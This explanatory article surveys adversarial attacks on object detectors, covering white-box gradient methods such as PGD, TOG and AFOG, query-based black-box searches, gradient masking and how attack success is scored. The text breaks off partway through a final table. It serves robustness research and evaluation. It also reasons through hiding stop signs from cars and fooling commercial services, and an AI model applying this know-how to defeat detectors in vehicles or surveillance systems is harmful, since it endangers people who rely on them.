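# Black-box and white-box attacks on object detectors: what the terms mean and when results can be compared

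## Object detectors, adversarial examples and threat models

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and usually a confidence score. Cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to find people, vehicles and road signs in camera images. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image that makes the detector miss an object, mislabel it or report an object that is not there. Researchers usually call such an attack white-box if the attacker has access to the detector's internal workings and black-box if not. This access matters because a detector outputs only a small part of what it computes.

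### One image, from pixels to boxes

Object detectors resize images before processing them, and the size varies between detectors. According to the Ultralytics documentation, the company's YOLO26 detector by default scales an image to fit inside a square of 640 by 640 pixels, with padding where the shape requires it. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn*, a common implementation of the older Faster R-CNN detector, the shorter edge becomes 800 pixels unless that would push the longer edge past 1,333. Resizing matters to an attacker because a pattern of pixel changes computed at one size will be resampled by a detector with a different input size.

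The network then proposes candidate boxes, far more of them than there are objects. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, give the number for the model's dense mode as 8,400 per image. What a candidate contains varies a little between detectors. For the older YOLOv3, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write it as

$$\hat{o}_i = (\hat{b}^x_i,\ \hat{b}^y_i,\ \hat{b}^W_i,\ \hat{b}^H_i,\ \hat{C}_i,\ \hat{p}_i)$$

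The first four numbers are the box's centre, width and height. $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains an object rather than background, and $\hat{p}_i$ lists the probability of each class. The candidate's confidence is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability. For example, a box with objectness 0.9 and a highest class probability of 0.8, for "person", has confidence 0.72. Many newer detectors, including YOLO26, have no separate objectness score. In these detectors, the class score also indicates whether the box contains an object, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*.

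The candidates then go through two filters. One is a confidence threshold, which removes candidates with low scores. By default, YOLO26 drops everything below 0.25, while PyTorch's Faster R-CNN keeps anything above 0.05. An attack that lowers a person's score to 0.15 would therefore remove the detection under YOLO26's default threshold but not under Faster R-CNN's.

Many of the remaining boxes are near-copies, since dozens may cover the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates by keeping the most confident box of a class, deleting every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeating the procedure with the boxes that are left. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 50 pixels sideways from the other, share 5,000 pixels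 and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. YOLO26 and PyTorch's Faster R-CNN both set the IoU limit for NMS at 0.5 by default, so they would keep both boxes.

The detector outputs short lists of boxes, labels and scores, all of the same length. YOLO26 returns at most 300 detections per image and PyTorch's Faster R-CNN at most 100. For the street photograph, a good detector returns three detections. The other 8,397 candidates and their scores stay inside the program, so an attacker who sees only the output cannot read them.

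An image classifier is simpler to attack than a detector because it gives one answer per image, from a fixed set of classes, and that answer is either right or wrong. A detector's list can have any length, and each entry can be wrong in its position, label or score. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), a study of attacks that hide people, gives this joint prediction of position, label and score as the reason detectors are harder to attack. NMS also makes attacks harder, because if an attacker pushes only the best box on the car below the threshold, one of the near-copies that NMS would have deleted takes its place. An early attack called DAG (Dense Adversary Generation) gets round this by changing a setting inside the detector, which requires access to the model's internals. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu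 and colleagues, 2020), DAG raises the overlap limit to 0.90 at an intermediate stage so that many proposed regions survive, and then attacks all of them together.

Detectors come in a few designs, and an attack on one may target a component that another lacks. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors, such as *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine each region. Transformer detectors, which began with DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), output a fixed number of predictions at once, label the spare ones "no object" and do not use non-maximum suppression (NMS).

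A model's name is not enough to identify which pipeline ran. YOLO26, for example, has a second output mode that skips NMS. Jocher and colleagues call that mode the default, but according to the current documentation, NMS runs unless the user turns it off. The two modes are therefore different targets for an attack on NMS, even though they share a name and weights.

### Adversarial examples and the detection loss

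An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Finding one is an optimisation problem. In the form that Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) use in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\ \theta,\ y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

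Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ the correct boxes and labels, and $\theta$ the detector's parameters. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The perturbation budget is the constraint that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.031. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice easily. An attacker can instead fix the wrong output in advance and search for the smallest change that produces it.

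Attackers usually set an L-infinity limit, though some limit the total squared change (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0) instead. The symbol $\epsilon$ can also mean different things in different attacks. Winter and colleagues compared three published attacks and found that $\epsilon$ was a strict limit on the finished image in EBAD but only a limit on each step of the optimisation in CAA. In OSFD, an $\epsilon$ of 5 produced changes as large as 7.

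For a detector, the loss has to cover everything that can go wrong with a box, and so it is a sum, usually a weighted one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$$

The classification term measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from the true class. The localisation term measures the distance between the coordinates of the predicted box and those of the true one. The objectness term penalises the detector for seeing an object in an empty box or nothing in a full one. (Where a detector has no objectness score, the class term absorbs this last part.)

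Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss, whereas in *TOG*, Chow and colleagues keep the parameters fixed and adjust the image. At each step they compute the gradient, which indicates for every pixel whether raising or lowering its value slightly would move the loss the way they want. They then shift every pixel a little in that direction and clip the result back into the budget. Ten such steps were enough in their experiments. Computing the gradient requires $\theta$ because the calculation runs backwards through the whole network. An attacker without the parameters has to find a useful direction in some other way, and most methods called black-box are ways to do this.

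### What the attacker wants

The choice of loss term decides what kind of error comes out. Four outcomes cover most of the literature:

- Vanishing: the detector no longer reports an object that is there.
- Mislabelling: the box stays in place but carries the wrong class. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples a stop sign becomes an umbrella.
- Fabrication: the detector reports objects that do not exist.
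- Random error: any wrong output will do, and the result is often a mixture of the other outcomes.

In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow and colleagues use the same objectness gradient for vanishing and fabrication attacks, following it in one direction to remove detections and in the other to add false ones. Their mislabelling attack uses the class term, and their random attack increases all the terms at once. Fabrication attacks can also target the filters. Daedalus, for example, shrinks the predicted boxes until they stop overlapping, so NMS does not delete them. Winter and colleagues also list rarer aims, such as shifting boxes off their objects or creating so many false boxes that the detector slows down.

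### How to score an attack

Scoring also uses IoU, this time between a predicted box and a true one. A prediction is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with the true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predictions that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold. To avoid relying on a single confidence threshold, evaluators rank all the predictions of a class by confidence, compute precision and recall down the ranking, and average the precision over evenly spaced levels of recall. This gives the average precision (AP) of that class, and the mean over all classes is mAP, the standard accuracy score of a detector. Attacks lower mAP. In *TOG*, for example, the vanishing attack reduced the mAP of one YOLOv3 model from 83.43% to 0.31% on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of test images.

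mAP can refer to more than one calculation. Winter and colleagues describe it as the mean of average precision over classes, generally at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues reserve the term for an average over both classes and several IoU thresholds, which is a stricter test because the higher thresholds require tighter boxes.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, but each paper here defines it differently. For vanishing attacks, Chow and colleagues count the objects detected in the clean image that no detected box covers after the attack. Another team, surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues, counts a vanishing attack as successful only if every box in the image is gone. For EBAD, a mislabelling attack, ASR is the share of images in which the detector gives the chosen object the chosen wrong label, with an IoU above 0.3. The two shifted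 boxes from earlier would match at that threshold but not at 0.5.

The street photograph shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the detector finds the person, the car and the stop sign perfectly in the clean image. One attacker makes the detector label the stop sign as an umbrella, as intended, without changing its box. Another makes the detector miss the stop sign entirely. Neither attack changes the detections of the person or the car.

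| Measure | Sign relabelled | Sign hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 100% |
| Recall | 67% | 67% |
| mAP over the three classes | 67% | 67% |
| AP with all classes merged into one | 100% | about 67% |
| ASR: share of objects no longer covered by a box | 0% | 33% |
| ASR: share of images with every box gone | 0% | 0% |
| ASR: share of images where the sign takes the chosen label | 100% | 0% |

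Both attacks give the same mAP, because in each case the detector gets the person and the car right and the stop sign wrong. Over a full test set with real umbrellas in it, the false umbrella would also count against the umbrella class, so relabelling could lower mAP somewhat more. The success rates run from 0% to 100% for the same two altered images. Winter and colleagues propose the merged-class score, which they call AP_loc, because it falls when an object disappears but does not change when only the label changes. They pair it with a classification success ratio, the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. By their formula that ratio would be 67% for both attacks here, so both scores are needed to tell hiding from relabelling.

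### Threat models

A success rate also means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic light detectors, the attacker tries to make the detector classify a red light as green or a green one as red. The study excludes vanishing attacks on the grounds that a car with a stored map of traffic lights could get round them. The attacker has the network's architecture, weights and data, but must use a single pattern that works on every image, which is harder than fitting a new perturbation to each one.

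The labels white-box and black-box are supposed to capture one of these parts, the attacker's knowledge. The target, which many papers call the victim, is the detector on which the attacker's success is measured. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. With query access, the attacker can submit chosen images to the target and read what it returns, but cannot see inside it. With no access, the attacker gets no response from the target before the final attack.

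"Black-box" can refer to either of the last two. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and vehicles, describes black-box attacks as operating "without model access" and in the same sentence lists query-based optimisation among their methods. Query access also varies in how much of the model's output the attacker can see. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran their black-box attack in one setting with only the position and label of each box, and in another with the model's confidence as well. Confidence scores let an attacker see that a change has weakened a detection before the box disappears. Without them, the attacker mostly has to wait for a box to move, change its label or disappear. Two research teams that both report a black-box attack on an object detector may therefore have tested different things.

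## White-box access: what it means to know the detector

An attacker with white-box access has the target's architecture (the network's layers and the connections between them) and its parameters, or weights (the millions of numbers set by training). With both, the attacker can run an exact copy of the detector on their own computer, compute gradients through it, read the candidate boxes that the target would discard, and change the copy's settings, as DAG does.

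### What different authors count as knowledge

Many published definitions require more than this, and they disagree about what to add. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, gives two definitions. The general one requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training). The one in the chapter on attacks at prediction time requires knowledge of the architecture and parameters. An attacker who knows the architecture and parameters but not the training data is therefore gray-box under the first definition and white-box under the second.

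In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defended image classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) include the defence in what a white-box attacker knows, but do not mention training. The one exception is that if the defence draws random numbers for each prediction, the attacker knows their distribution but not the numbers.

| Definition | Architecture and parameters | Training data and procedure | Preprocessing | Defence |
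|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, general | Architecture named, parameters implied | Data and hyperparameters | Not named | Included |
| Vassilev and colleagues, prediction time | Included | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Included | Included | No access in digital attacks | Included by implication |
| Winter and colleagues | Included | Included | Not named | Not named |
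| Athalye and colleagues | Included | Not named | Not named | Included, except random draws |

The preprocessing column matters despite its blank entries. Nguyen and colleagues give the white-box attacker complete knowledge of the model, but they also say that digital attackers, who change pixels directly, have no access to the preprocessing. It is unclear whether such an attacker knows the resizing step but cannot alter it, or does not know what it is.

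### Why study such a well-informed attacker

Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. Random testing is poor at finding that case. In an example from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a system fails on one input in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker with access to gradients can use them to search for a failure directly.

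Another argument comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and rely only on a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that such a secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A detector's weights are hard to replace, because that means training again, and often they are not secret. Anyone can download detectors trained on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs, through toolkits such as MMDetection. If a company deploys one of these unchanged, a white-box attacker only needs to find out which one it is.

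### A white-box attack, step by step

The gradient steps that Chow and colleagues take in TOG (Targeted Objectness Gradient), their family of attacks from 2020, follow the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD). One step turns the current image $x'_t$ into the next:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\Gamma\left(\nabla_{x'_t}\,\mathcal{L}^*(x'_t,\ \mathcal{O}^*;\ \theta)\right)\right]$$

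Here $\mathcal{O}^*$ is the list of detections the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ measures how far the detector's output is from that list. The function $\Gamma$ keeps only the sign of the gradient $\nabla$ at each pixel value, so pixel values move by the same amount $\alpha$ whether their gradient is large or small. The projection $\Pi$ clips the result back into the perturbation budget.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the gradient at that pixel stays negative, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would raise it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The attacker has to recompute the gradient at each step because it is only reliable for images close to the current one.

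TOG gets its different outcomes from this one procedure by changing the loss, the list and the direction of the step:

| Outcome | Loss terms | List | Attacker moves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | All three | The correct objects | Up |
| Vanishing | Objectness | Empty | Down |
| Fabrication | Objectness | Empty | Up |
| Mislabelling | All three | The correct boxes with chosen wrong labels | Down |

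For the street photograph, the mislabelling list would contain the person, the car, and an umbrella exactly where the stop sign is. Since only one label differs from the truth, the box and objectness terms keep the boxes where they are while the class term changes the label. On PASCAL VOC, the random-error attack cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 from 83.43% to 0.56% and that of a Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 2.64%. TOG works on both because it does not depend on a region-proposal stage, which only Faster R-CNN has.

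A more recent attack, AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), also learns where in the image to concentrate the change. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, build the altered image from two maps:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x + A \odot P\right)$$

$P$ is the perturbation, which starts as random noise within the budget. $A$ is an attention map, which starts at 1 everywhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. For example, a change of 4 becomes 6 where $A$ is 1.5 and 2 where $A$ is 0.5. At each step the attacker computes one loss, the sum of a box term and a class term, and uses its gradient to update both $P$ and $A$. If the image is unlabelled, AFOG treats the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer, so the attacker needs neither training data nor human labels.

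On COCO, AFOG cut the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features) from 42.1 to 4.1 in ten steps, with a budget of 0.031. Across twelve transformer detectors, adding the attention map improved the attack's results by 15.1% on average. When AFOG failed, the object that the detector still found was usually the main subject of the photograph. In one such image, the attention map had missed a fire hydrant altogether.

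### Where "knowing the model" runs out

In all of these results, the attackers tested on the exact model whose gradients they had computed. Small changes to that setup show how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker.

An attacker who knows the target is a YOLOv3, but holds a different YOLOv3, does not have white-box access by the definition used here. Winter and colleagues tested this case with TOG. On the YOLOv3 from TOG's own code, the random-error attack cut mAP from 78.72% to 1.88%. On MMDetection's YOLOv3, the same attack cut mAP only from 75.84% to 59.47%, and the other TOG variants left it between 66.87% and 70.24%. The test does not isolate the effect of the weights, because two implementations can also differ in preprocessing and training data, and Winter and colleagues do not say whether the training data matched. But it does show that knowing the architecture alone does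 little to help an attack like TOG.

An attack built with the detector's exact weights can still weaken when only the image size changes. Chow and colleagues built TOG images for a YOLOv3 running at 416 by 416 pixels and reduced its mAP to 0.56%. On the same images, the detector recovered to 12.16% when it ran at 480 by 480 and to 25.26% at 352 by 352. Shrinking hurts the attack more because it discards fine detail in the perturbation. RAP, which targets the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN, is more fragile. It left that detector with 4.78% mAP at the size it was built for and 53.21% at a size only 100 pixels larger on each side.

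AFOG is fragile too. Winter and colleagues ran it against DETR with a maximum pixel change of 30 out of 255, about four times AFOG's own budget. The attack cut DETR's score on their test set from 80.3% to 13.23%, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions brought the score back up to 66.56%. The attacker knew every weight in DETR, but the attack did not account for the resizing, which happens outside the network. An attacker who knows the resizing method can often treat it as one more layer and compute the gradient through it, so this is a weakness of AFOG as run here and not necessarily a limit on white-box attackers.

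A third case is probably common in practice: the target's owner downloads a public checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and trains it further on their own images, a step known as fine-tuning. The attacker has the checkpoint but not the final weights. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on clean PASCAL VOC images and, apparently, tested it on attack images built with the original weights:

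| Attack | mAP before fine-tuning | mAP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| EBAD, budget 10 | 22.0% | 48.7% |
| CAA, strength 30 | 6.0% | 17.1% |
| OSFD | 6.6% | 8.3% |

EBAD and CAA try to change labels, while OSFD distorts the features inside the network. After fine-tuning, the share of objects that the detector found and labelled correctly against EBAD rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, while its score for finding objects of any class barely changed. Winter and colleagues attribute the recovery to fine-tuning on images closer to the test set. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning changed how the detector assigns classes more than it changed the underlying features.

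Evidence from related tasks also suggests that an attacker who has the pretrained model a target was built from may gain much of the benefit of white-box access without having access to the target itself. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) builds attacks on public vision transformers and uses them against models fine-tuned from those transformers, including an object detector. In its tests on models with adversarial pre-training, the attacks succeeded almost 10% more often when the owner had used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions, than when the owner had retrained all the weights. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also finds that shared pretraining strongly affects whether an attack transfers between models that tell real faces from fake ones, though it trained each configuration only once.

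In the last case, the attacker knows every weight of the detector but doesn't know that a defence protects it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested this case in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) using adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that cover a small area and can change its pixels without limit. They optimised the patches with full access to eleven detectors but without the defences. With no defence, average precision for people averaged 30.74% across the detectors. The best three defences, which find the patch and remove it, raised this to about 76%.

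Zheng and colleagues call this a white-box setting and a worst case, which it may be for the detectors alone. Carlini and colleagues would consider it a weak test of a defence, because they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence and regard stopping one as a bare minimum. They want an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence with access to the full system. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which substantially bypassed existing defences, although defences with complex or random components held up better. The 76% therefore reflects both the strength of the defences and the attacker's ignorance of them.

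A white-box attack depends on being able to differentiate the whole calculation, from the pixels the attacker can change to the boxes the detector outputs. The weights are the largest part of that calculation, but it also includes resizing and any defences. The attacker needs the architecture too, because the weights are useless without it. The training data and training procedure are not part of the calculation, so an attacker who has the weights can run PGD just as well without knowing them. They are useful to an attacker who lacks the weights and has to train a substitute. A definition of white-box access should therefore require knowledge of the preprocessing, but not of the training set.

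### Does white-box success limit every weaker attacker?

Researchers often treat a white-box result as a ceiling: if an attacker with full access can fool the detector on 40% of images, an attacker with less access should manage at most 40%. The argument behind this is sound as far as it goes. Someone who holds the weights can always ignore them, send queries to their own copy, or build the attack on a different model. Athalye and colleagues accordingly call the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one. For the same goal, budget and target, if $S^*_{\text{white}}$ is the success rate of the best possible attack with full access and $S^*_{\text{weaker}}$ that of the best possible attack with less, then

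$$S^*_{\text{weaker}} \le S^*_{\text{white}}$$

But an experiment measures the success rate of one method with one set of settings, not $S^*_{\text{white}}$. We can conclude only that this rate is also no higher than $S^*_{\text{white}}$, not whether it is above or below what a weaker attacker could achieve.

An attack with full access to a detector can do far less damage than is possible. AFOG reduced one transformer detector, DETA, from 62.9 to 25.6 mAP, while Yahn and colleagues' own vanishing variant, with the same access and number of steps, reduced it to 3.7. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD images built on Faster R-CNN, with no access to DETR, removed 93.4% of DETR's mAP, whereas AFOG with full access removed about 84% even before resizing. OSFD was the more damaging attack, and no one has shown that anything was wrong with DETR's gradients.

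Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may contain a step that has no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. It may add randomness, so that a gradient from one run is wrong for the next. It may also repeat a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks towards zero or explodes. PGD then stalls, and the defence looks strong. An attack built on another model is unaffected because it never uses the target's gradients, and a query attack can work from the target's outputs alone.

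Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven depended on misleading gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. For defences that first clean the image with a function $g$ and then pass it to the model $f$, the repair is short. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker runs $g$ normally in the forward direction and pretends, on the way back, that it did nothing:

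$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. In both cases the attacker already had the necessary knowledge, but the first evaluation did not use it.

Gradients can also vanish with no defence present. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, found models so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Limited numerical precision then made the gradient zero. A modified loss function solved the problem.

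Comparing strong and weak attackers is therefore a useful test. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to run transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks alongside white-box ones, and to treat any case in which the weaker attack does better as strong evidence of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as a single large step beating many small ones, or a larger budget failing to raise the success rate. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not catch every case, though researchers had begun to use them as if they did.

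*Fluently Lying* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to rule out gradient masking in a detector. It tests EMS-YOLO, a detector whose spiking neurons either fire or stay silent and so have no ordinary derivative. White-box attacks had a strong effect on it and transferred attacks had none, which the paper takes as evidence against masking. This evidence is reasonable but incomplete, because transferred attacks can also fail when the model used to create them is a poor match for the target, and the study left query attacks for future work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure that covers both deterministic and random systems.

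Carlini and colleagues also recommend running several attacks on each image and counting the model as fooled if any of them succeeds. The combined success rate is at least as high as that of the best single attack, so it is a better estimate of the highest rate an attacker could achieve. Detector studies cannot combine attacks this way using mAP, because it is computed by ranking predictions from the whole test set together. They would need a per-object or per-image success rate instead.

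## Black-box as query access: submitting images and reading the output

An attacker with query access submits an altered image to the target and uses the output to choose the next image. The attacker must be able to both choose the input and read the output, and a real system can restrict either ability.

### Choosing the input

Most definitions give the attacker full control of the input. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) starts from the standard black-box setting, in which the attacker can submit any image to a classifier and receives the probability of every class. A web service that accepts uploads comes close to this, because the attacker can set every pixel value, send the file, and send it again with a single value changed.

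A camera in the street gives much less control. Someone who wants to hide a stop sign from passing cars can put a sticker on it, but distance, angle, light and the lens then determine which pixel values reach the detector. The same sticker produces a different image each time, so a small change in the output might be due to a cloud and not to the sticker. Each try also takes minutes instead of milliseconds. (An attacker who owns the same device may be able to feed image files into it directly, which restores full control.)

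Upload services have limits too, mostly on the number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai's commercial classifier cost at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400. Researchers express such limits as a query budget. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), the attacker may query the model adaptively up to a budget Q. Adaptive querying lets the attacker choose each image based on earlier replies, which the search requires.

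Submitting images helps an attacker only if they can read the output. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reserves "black-box" for attackers who can query the model and uses "no-box" for the case without any queries.

### Reading the output

The table lists what "the output" of a detector can mean, from most to least informative, for the stop sign in the street photograph.

| What the attacker reads | Reply for the stop sign | What the attacker can follow |
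|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates before NMS, or a loss value | Every candidate box on the sign, with its scores | Changes to each near-copy, however low its score |
| Final boxes, labels and scores | One box, "stop sign", 0.62 | The score of the surviving box, down to the threshold |
| Final boxes and labels | One box, "stop sign" | Whether the box moves, changes its label or disappears |
| Behaviour | The car brakes | One yes or no per try |

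A deployed detector does not normally return a loss value. An attacker can compute a loss from the detector's output and the result they want, but the full detection loss requires the raw candidate detections. An experiment that gives the attacker a loss value may therefore assume more access than a commercial service provides.

Final boxes with scores leave out a lot of the information in the raw candidates, because NMS removes it. Suppose the best candidate on the stop sign scores 0.90 and a near-copy scores 0.88. A change to the image lowers the best candidate's score to 0.60 and leaves the near-copy's unchanged. The attacker has made good progress, but the returned score falls by only 0.02, because the near-copy is now the box that survives NMS.

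Researchers who attack classifiers divide query attacks into score-based, where the attacker gets confidence scores, and decision-based, where they get only the label. Detectors do not fit this division neatly. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) places its setting between the two, because the attacker gets the winning class's score for each box the detector returns but not the scores for the other classes. Even without scores, a detector returns box coordinates, which can shift gradually as an attack takes effect.

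A car's behaviour is the hardest output to use. The car may brake because of its radar, or react only after the same detection appears in several frames. If it fails to brake, the attacker does not know whether the detector missed the sign or another part of the system overrode the detection.

### How the threshold hides progress

Suppose the detector has a confidence threshold of 0.50 and the attacker makes a series of changes that each lower the stop sign's score.

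| Changes so far | Score inside the detector | Reply with scores | Reply without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | Stop sign, 0.62 | Stop sign |
| 1 | 0.57 | Stop sign, 0.57 | Stop sign |
| 2 | 0.51 | Stop sign, 0.51 | Stop sign |
| 3 | 0.46 | No box | No box |
| 4 | 0.12 | No box | No box |

Without scores, the first two changes look like failures. After the third change the box disappears, and the attacker can't see any further progress, with or without scores.

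If the attacker only wants the sign to vanish from this detector, they have succeeded at that point. But they may want a safety margin, for example because the image will later pass through a detector with a lower threshold. At YOLO26's default of 0.25, the box would reappear with a score of 0.46 but not with 0.12, and the attacker cannot tell from the replies which score the box has. Fabrication attacks have this problem from the start, since a false box's score may have to rise from near zero to 0.50 before the attacker sees the box. The owner's choice of threshold therefore affects how much an attacker can learn. PyTorch's Faster R-CNN, with its default of 0.05, would have shown every step in the table.

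### Searching with scores

The most direct substitute for a gradient is to measure it. In ZOO, Chen and colleagues raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+h e_i)-f(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the quantity the attacker wants to change (such as the stop sign's score), $h$ is a small step, and $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. This central difference takes two queries per pixel value. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, count sending an input to the model and noting the result as one query.

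A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values, so one full gradient takes 2,457,600 queries, at two per value. These would take almost seven hours at 10 milliseconds per query and cost about $5,900 at the Clarifai price. The white-box attack TOG used ten gradient steps, which would require more than 24 million queries for one image if the gradients were measured this way.

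Chen and colleagues avoid the full calculation by updating only a small batch of pixel values at a time and trying the important ones first. Ilyas and colleagues instead test random directions that change the whole image at once, a method known as natural evolution strategies (NES):

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is an image of random noise, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If adding a noise pattern raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score, the pattern is roughly a direction of increasing score, and the sum weights each pattern by how strongly it changed the score. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the estimate. With 25 patterns, each step uses 50 queries, so a budget of 4,000 queries allows 80 steps. The estimate is rough but was good enough against an image classifier, where the median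 attack took 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of the number needed for one full central-difference gradient on the same network.

Random search uses no gradient. The attacker changes the image, submits it, and keeps the change if the score moved toward the attacker's goal. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes changes in square blocks at random positions.

Changing pixels in large blocks makes the search much smaller. Liang and colleagues start with squares that cover 5% of the image, or about 143 pixels on a side in a 640 by 640 image, so one query tests a change to about 61,000 values together. They halve the area at set points during the attack, and after 2,000 queries the squares are about 25 pixels wide, which allows finer corrections.

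An attacker can also change very few pixels, but strongly. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) used a local search that tries a few pixels, keeps those that most reduce the probability of the true class, and then searches near them. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs for classifiers, the search altered about 0.5% of the pixels per image, which would be about 2,000 pixels in a 640 by 640 image.

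### Searching without scores

A decision-based attacker has to get a graded signal out of yes-or-no replies. One way is to measure distance. Bhambri and colleagues describe an attack on classifiers, Opt-Attack, that picks a direction $\theta$ and asks how far the image has to move in that direction before the label changes. For a vanishing attack on a detector, the same quantity would be

$$g(\theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0:\ \text{no box on the sign in } x+\lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right\}$$

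Each query shows only whether the box is present, but the attacker can find the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten queries narrow it down to about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then tries other directions to find a shorter distance. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also minimises the distance to this boundary, for an attacker who gets only the top label from a source such as an online service.

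Ilyas and colleagues use random noise instead. They add many different noise patterns to the image and count how often the label they want still appears. With a detector, an attacker might find that the stop sign is detected in 41 of 50 noisy copies before a change and in 33 after it. The change therefore helped, even though the detector still finds the sign in the image without noise. But this comparison takes 100 queries.

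Tests on a classifier show how quickly the number of queries needed can grow as the classifier returns less information. In each test, the attack had to make the classifier output one particular wrong label.

| Reply | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
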